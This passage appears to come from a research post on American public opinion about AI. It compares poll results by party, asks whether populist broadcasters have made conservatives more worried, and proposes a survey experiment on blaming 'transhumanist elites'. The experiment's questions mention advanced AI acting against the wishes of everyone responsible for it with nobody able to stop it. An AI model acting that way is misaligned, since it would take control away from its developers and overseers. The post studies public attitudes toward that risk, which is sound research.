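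These figures are probably too high. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and the one about Congress contains two claims, so a voter who only wanted Congress to do something might have agreed with both. Answers in the same survey also depended on the alternatives offered. Banning local data centres had the support of 57 percent of voters when the only other choice was data centres with no AI rules, but 38 percent when the other choice came with safety rules.

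*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The phrase "human control" is itself ambiguous, since it would cover an AI that obeyed only Sam Altman.

### Have conservatives become more worried?

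Bannon and Allen have been warning their audience about AI since at least 2023, but they do not seem to have made conservatives as a whole more afraid. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity in 2023 and 44 percent in September 2026. The share rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals, who are unlikely to have got the idea from War Room.

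Republicans have even grown more confident that AI will act in the public interest. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of Republicans with this confidence rose from 45 percent in late 2024 to 56 percent in August 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 56 to 44 percent.

The most likely explanation for the fall in conservative concern is Trump, who returned to office between the polls and has been friendly to the AI industry. Bannon's warnings may have kept concern from falling further, and his listeners are only some of the conservatives polled. But the trends suggest that he hasn't frightened the wider right about AI.

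| Poll | Belief | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Losing control is a serious risk that Congress should address | 87% | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84% | 83% |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Confident in AI to act in the public interest | 44% | 56% |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | AI needs strict regulation | 62% | 57% |
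| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |

Few Americans trust the people who would have to control AI. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that two-thirds of Americans held that doubt in May 2026, though Republicans were divided. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI.

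Distrust may matter less to people's choice of remedy than one would think. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 14,239 observations, found that perceived risk predicted preferences about regulation much more strongly than trust did. In one of its models, the coefficient for seeing AI as a high risk was 0.63, compared with 0.13 for high trust in technology firms and 0.12 for high trust in government. But "risk" could include the risk that bad people will use AI, so the result doesn't show that fear of AI itself drives the demand for regulation.

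### An experiment that would help

An experiment on the transhumanist-elite frame would need conservative participants, including many who listen to populist programmes. A few days beforehand, researchers would ask them how much they trust possible builders of AI, such as OpenAI, Musk's company, the federal government and a Christian university. Each participant would have to choose their own trusted builder, because the populist right can't agree on one.

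The researchers would then assign each person at random to one of four short recordings by the same speaker:

- **Control only.** Engineers can't reliably make advanced AI do what they intend, so it may act against everyone.
- **Elite only.** The builders want to live for ever and leave ordinary people behind. The speaker doesn't mention whether the AI would obey them.
- **Combined.** The builders want these things and can't control what they are making.
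- **Baseline.** The speaker talks about something unrelated to AI.

The three recordings about AI should predict equally terrible outcomes. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might only mean that one recording was scarier.

Afterwards, participants would rate how likely it is that AI systems will act against the wishes of everyone responsible for them, including their developers, with nobody able to stop them. A separate question would ask about powerful people using obedient AI to dominate others. If the elite-only group rated loss of control as less likely than the baseline group did, blaming elites would be reducing concern about it. If they rated it as more likely, blame would be drawing attention to it. Comparing the combined and control-only groups would show whether blaming elites weakens a warning about loss of control when people have heard both.

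Finally, everyone would read the same plan to build a superintelligence, with half told that the builder was someone they distrusted and half that it was someone they trusted. They would then rate, from 1 to 5, their support for the project and for making the builder prove first that the system could be controlled.

Most people would probably prefer the trusted builder whatever they had heard, so the important result is the size of the gap in support between the two builders. Suppose average support in the control-only group was 1.8 for the distrusted builder and 2.2 for the trusted one. Those people would be wary of the project whoever built it. If the averages in the elite-only group were 1.5 and 3.5, people would have learned from the recording that the danger mostly goes away when their own side is in charge.

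The experiment would be affordable. It would have eight groups, one for each combination of four recordings and two kinds of builder. Researchers would need about 500 people in each group, or 4,000 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.25-point difference between two such gaps, assuming that answers have a standard deviation of one point. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment was larger, with 4,800 people.

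A single recording can't reproduce years of listening to a trusted host, but researchers could ask the questions again a month later to see whether any effect lasted. They could also use real broadcasts. War Room's October 2025 interview with Max Tegmark comes close to the combined message, and researchers could play it to some conservatives with his remarks about losing control of AI and to others without them.
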